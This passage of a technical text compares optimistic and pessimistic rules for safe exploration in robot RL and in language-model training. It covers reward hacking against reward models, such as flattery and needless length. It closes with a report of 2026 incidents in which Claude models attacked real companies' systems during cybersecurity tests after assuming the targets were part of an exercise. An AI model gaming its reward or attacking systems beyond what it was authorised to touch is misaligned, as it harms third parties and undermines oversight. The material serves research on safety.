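As and colleagues tested ActSafe on a pendulum and a cart-pole against two other agents. One was ActSafe without pessimism, which checked safety only under its average model. The other was OPAX, which seeks information without a safety limit and, like BayesExp and Inq, ignores losses while exploring. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety costs, while both of the others incurred some. ActSafe also had a lower final reward than the other two, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

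In Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe exceeded the limit far less than three earlier algorithms over ten runs, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. The comparison is fair because all four algorithms started with the same 200,000 unconstrained steps, but it doesn't count any harm done during those steps.

As and colleagues also created three tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal. ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and breached the limit only once. In a cart-pole task with an effort penalty like the one Curi and colleagues used, ActSafe also did better than an optimistic agent that received a bonus for uncertainty. Evidently, seeking information can overcome the reluctance to act that made Thompson sampling fail, even when the agent is pessimistic about harm.

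Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same two kinds of task, checking each policy against 30 sampled models. In five runs of each task, the agent stayed within the safety limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. When they checked policies against the average model instead, the agent exceeded the limit in both tasks. This is good evidence for pessimism about harm, because the two agents differed only in how they checked safety.

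The comparison with ActSafe mostly concerns speed. SBSRL found a near-optimal policy for the pendulum sooner than either of two ActSafe variants. It can pursue reward from the start, whereas the ActSafe variants began with three and five episodes of pure exploration. Vignola and colleagues used the same number of models and the same sampling method for both algorithms, so differences in computation are unlikely to explain the result.

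That sampling method makes a new draw at every step of a simulated path, so SBSRL's safety theorem, which requires fixed models, does not cover it. In a separate test of three methods, the agent committed no violations when it kept its models or made a new draw at every step. It committed small violations on the cart-pole task when it drew new models from the posterior for each episode. The reported averages and standard deviations match what a single breach in five runs would produce. Fresh draws should be riskier in theory, but one run is weak evidence that they are.

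The implementation also enforces the limit only through a penalty. The planner subtracts a fixed multiple of any predicted cost above the limit from the reward, so a large enough predicted reward could outweigh a predicted breach. This caused no violations in the main experiments, but the rewards there were modest and familiar to the designers, who could set the penalty accordingly.

For harder tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the 30 models with five neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply. They tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Each run began with offline learning from data that an imperfect and possibly unsafe policy had collected. SBSRL then stayed within the limit throughout online training in all 25 runs of each task. MBPO, a similar algorithm without pessimism, exceeded the limit in some tasks. SBSRL also earned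 more reward than SOOPER, a safe-exploration algorithm that Wendl and colleagues published in 2026. These results exclude any harm that the original policy did while collecting the data.

The race car started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but slow policy and then learned for 75 episodes. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on the original policy and kept collision costs within the limit. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

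### How much a clean record proves

Five runs without a violation are weak evidence that violations are rare. Even if each run had a 45% chance of a violation, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five. With three runs, the chance per run could be as high as 63% for the same 5% result. With 25 independent runs it could be 11%, but the 25 runs on each task shared only five starting points, so they were not fully independent. Even if we treat the race car's 225 episodes as independent, they are compatible with a breach in about one episode in 75.

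These experiments are better at showing that a safeguard makes a difference than at comparing whole algorithms. Violations appeared when As and colleagues removed only the pessimism from an agent, and Vignola and colleagues found the same. Comparisons between whole algorithms are harder to interpret because several things change at once. McCarthy and colleagues used different amounts of optimism in different environments. They also used two versions of WCSAC, because the one they used on Safety-Gymnasium never solved the maze, and added a small reward along the long route to encourage agents to explore it. Curi and colleagues used the same networks for optimism and Thompson sampling, but those networks suited one rule much better than the other.

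Combining these results into a ranking of the four rules would also be a mistake. An effort penalty, a full queue and a collision with a tyre are different hazards, and an agent's record on one is weak evidence of its record on another. The theory predicts that the rules differ most in how they respond to the size of a possible loss, so a more direct experiment would vary only the size of that loss.

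## The same rules in language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between optimism and pessimism as designers of robots. For a language model, an action is an answer to a prompt, and the uncertainty is about how highly people would rate that answer.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption, which is that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

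$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of 1 point means that people prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers with high scores.

The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores for unfamiliar answers are partly guesswork. Training the language model to maximize those scores tends to favor answers whose scores are too high, just as greedy choice favored overestimated actions in the example with 1,000 actions. This is called reward hacking, and common forms are flattery and needless length.

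To limit it, developers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, by maximising the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The penalty gives weak protection against a large error in the reward model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model gives one bad answer a score of 2 and every other answer 0. The multiplier for the bad answer is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the original model gave that answer once in a million times, the trained model gives it 99.8% of the time.

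### One formula with two signs

An ordinary reward model produces a single score for each answer, with no sign of how reliable it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, which might come from several reward models trained separately. They then derive a single number to use in training:

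$$\tilde{r} = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\pm r/\beta}\right].$$

The formula with plus signs is optimistic. It comes from shifting all rewards so that none is above zero, treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is ideal, and averaging that probability over the possible rewards.

With minus signs, it is pessimistic. Here the derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the believed distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays a price for the change. The adversary minimises

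$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p),$$

and the best way to do so is to reweight each possible reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which makes low rewards more likely. Substituting that distribution gives the formula.

Suppose ten reward models score the same answer. Eight give it 1, and two find something wrong and give it −1, for an average of 0.6. The formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Average minus variance penalty |
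|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

When $\beta$ is large, the adversary is penalized heavily for changing the distribution, so both values stay close to the average. When $\beta$ is small, they approach the best and worst of the ten scores. The last column subtracts $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ from the average, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. This formula is exact if the possible rewards follow a bell curve, but here it gives values as low as −2.96, although no reward model gave a score below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small groups of reward models, because a few scores are too little data to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

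In the test problem, the optimistic value of a single try is about $1 + \beta \log 0.05$. This is 0.70 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the agent tries, and −2.0 when $\beta$ is 1, so it stays. Unlike an ordinary optimist, this agent accounts for the 5% probability. But the value would barely change if the loss were a million instead of 100.

The pessimistic version is more sensitive to rare harm than the pessimistic agents in earlier sections, because it has no plausibility threshold and so never ignores a harm for being improbable. A harm with a small probability $p$ makes the value negative once the loss exceeds roughly $\beta \log(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1.4 points outweighs a near-certain gain of 1. This sensitivity also makes the agent turn down many good answers.

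Because one $\beta$ serves both purposes, a developer who raises it to keep the language model closer to its original behaviour also makes the model less pessimistic about reward. Hahami and colleagues point out that the two settings could be separate.

Like other measures of uncertainty based on disagreement, the formula does not protect against an error that all the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

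### Subtracting curiosity

A language model can also exploit a reward model's errors without further training. In best-of-N sampling, it writes $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As $N$ grows, the chance of including a good answer rises, but so does the chance of including a bad one that the reward model overrates.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by reversing a technique for exploration. A curious agent trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a situation is new. It adds the error to its reward, so it seeks out new situations. Yu and colleagues subtract it instead. Their small network learns to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical answers, and they choose the answer with the highest value of

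$$\hat{r}(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score, $T$ its internal features, $P$ the prediction and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a lower confidence bound.

They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best value of $N$ and then at $N = 512$.

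| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised accuracy at 512 answers by 9.6 percentage points. The main reported gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative increases, equal to 3.3 and 11.1 percentage points.

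On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was no longer reliable on these problems and mostly rewarded answers that looked thorough. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, but its bias toward familiar-looking answers still helped. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. The wrong answer did not follow the required format, so some of the improvement may come from selecting correctly formatted answers rather than better-reasoned ones.

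The penalty needs a suitable measure of familiarity. When the small network predicted the features of a random network, as in some curiosity methods, accuracy at 512 answers was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own features. Larger versions of the small network had about half the prediction error but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

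Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a similar signal during training. They built a reward model that compresses each answer to the information that predicts human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers lay far from ordinary ones in this compressed space. They penalised that distance during training and proved that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

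### What the linear theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which each answer is a list of normally distributed numbers. The true reward is a weighted sum of a few of them. The reward model weights these few numbers correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant numbers, such as length. Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of the irrelevant part of the reward model's score divided by that of the relevant part.

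Ordinary best-of-N then achieves a share

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the true reward it could get by picking the best of the $N$ answers. If the two parts vary equally, this is 71%. The reward of the best answer grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the shortfall also keeps growing. With a strong enough penalty on the irrelevant numbers, the shortfall stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $N$, and it becomes negligible compared with the best answer's reward.

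The small network can provide this penalty because its training answers differ only in the relevant numbers. Training never corrects its predictions for the irrelevant numbers, so its error measures how unusual those numbers are in a given answer.

The theorem does not explain the fall in accuracy from 79.3% to 71.5%, because ordinary best-of-N keeps improving in this simplified case, where it gets a fixed share of a growing reward. The theorem can also require a very large $N$ before it guarantees that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-N. With one irrelevant number and all the scales set to 1, about 200 answers are enough. With 100 irrelevant numbers and the same $\rho$, the limit on the shortfall is about 10, and ordinary best-of-N falls that far short only when $N$ exceeds $10^{250}$. The penalty may help at much smaller $N$, as it did in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee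 it.

### Cautious training followed by bolder training

Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in two stages. They first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed set of human preferences without a separate reward model. A setting, $\beta$, controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. They then trained the model online to raise its average score from three reward models, and also checked its accuracy on GSM8K.

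The language model, Qwen3-14B, had about 14 billion parameters, and each reward model had about 1.7 billion. Sahoo and colleagues measured reward hacking by comparing the score with accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and adding up the gap over the online stage whenever the score was higher. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative setting, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

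One hypothesis is that conservative training narrows the range of answers the model gives. The reward models would disagree more about answers in that range, and online training would then exploit the disagreement. Online training would also have fewer ways to find real improvements.

The measurements support this explanation only in part. Disagreement rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the model's word choices was almost the same in all three cases, and increased slightly during the online stage for the most conservative model. That model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data rather than further from it. The paper states a proposition that a higher $\beta$ reduces variety, but the proof in the appendix reaches the opposite conclusion.

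The measure of reward hacking is also doubtful. The gap was negative most of the time, and in the least conservative run it reached about −3 million, presumably because the starting score was close to zero. Three totals would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty in the online stage, so the experiment did not vary offline caution on its own.

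Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence against subtracting uncertainty from a reward, because the online stage was greedy rather than pessimistic. It maximised the average of three scores and ignored the disagreement between them. The experiment does give a reason to doubt that a cautious starting point protects a model from what it learns later. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more settings, tasks and model families.

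### Optimism while collecting judgements

Developers can also collect new human judgements during training. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a fixed set of comparisons can't adapt to what the model still needs to learn, so it uses expensive human feedback inefficiently.

Collecting more comparisons may not be enough if the model samples answers as usual. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) warns that such a model may never produce the best answer if it gives that answer a low probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Until it appears, no one can judge it, so training gets no feedback favoring it.

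Several recent methods therefore add a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. In *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), each round has four steps:

1. The current version of the model writes one answer, and the previous version writes another.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. It adds the bonus to the new scores and computes the best policy for the total.

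An unfamiliar answer thus gets a bonus when a person will judge it and a penalty when it will go to a user. This matches the earlier division between online and offline learning. If the bonus leads to a bad answer, a judge rejects it and the reward model improves, so the loss is small and recoverable. This argument for the bonus is weaker when a language model can run programs or send messages, because its actions may take effect before anyone judges them.

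### Posterior sampling in plain language

A language model can also follow one of the rules explicitly. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) prompt three language models, without further training, to carry out PSRL, the version of posterior sampling for MDPs. The first model draws a hypothesis from a written summary of what the agent knows and how sure it is. The second chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. The third updates the summary after each episode.

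They tested the agent on five kinds of task, using GPT-4o unless stated otherwise:

- **Bandit.** One of five arms paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 rounds, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when the sampling model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was raised to 1.2.
- **Customer service.** The agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem. If its list of possible causes included the right one, it did far better than three other designs of language-model agent. GPT-4o's own lists sometimes left it out, and the agent then did about as well as the others.
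- **RiverSwim.** On a river shortened to three states, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary PSRL with the stronger o1-mini. It failed again on a longer river.
- **Combination lock.** The agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, with feedback on each digit. It explored the 720 possible codes more effectively than the other designs.
- **Wordle.** The agent had six attempts to find a five-letter word and again did better than the other designs. Giving the best of those designs a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did not make it significantly better than the agent with GPT-4o.

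Arumugam and Griffiths expect the method to improve as language models do. The models they used are now old, so the planning failures on the longer river may no longer occur. They also report preliminary results with a version of information-directed sampling.

None of these tasks contains an action that could do serious harm. In the test problem, an agent that sampled faithfully from the posterior would have the usual 99.4% chance of trying the risky action within 100 rounds. An agent that sampled less faithfully might be safer. At lower temperatures, the sampling model in the bandit task often favoured the arm with the most successes instead of drawing at random, and a model that always named the most probable hypothesis would stay in every round of the test problem. A temperature chosen for better exploration could therefore also determine how often the agent takes dangerous actions. The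 customer-service task shows a different risk, which is that the agent will never draw the hypothesis that an action is harmful if the written summary leaves it out.

### The incidents of 2026

Some Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and their attacks would have been harmless only if the targets had been part of an exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one model recognised its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Researchers later replayed part of another model's transcript and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was going ahead. In further replays, stronger hints that the systems were real made this model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly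 change its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that they were real. At 5%, a pessimist with the 1% threshold from the test problem would have stopped. Going ahead resembles optimism, but there is no evidence that the models followed any of the four rules, and Anthropic attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.
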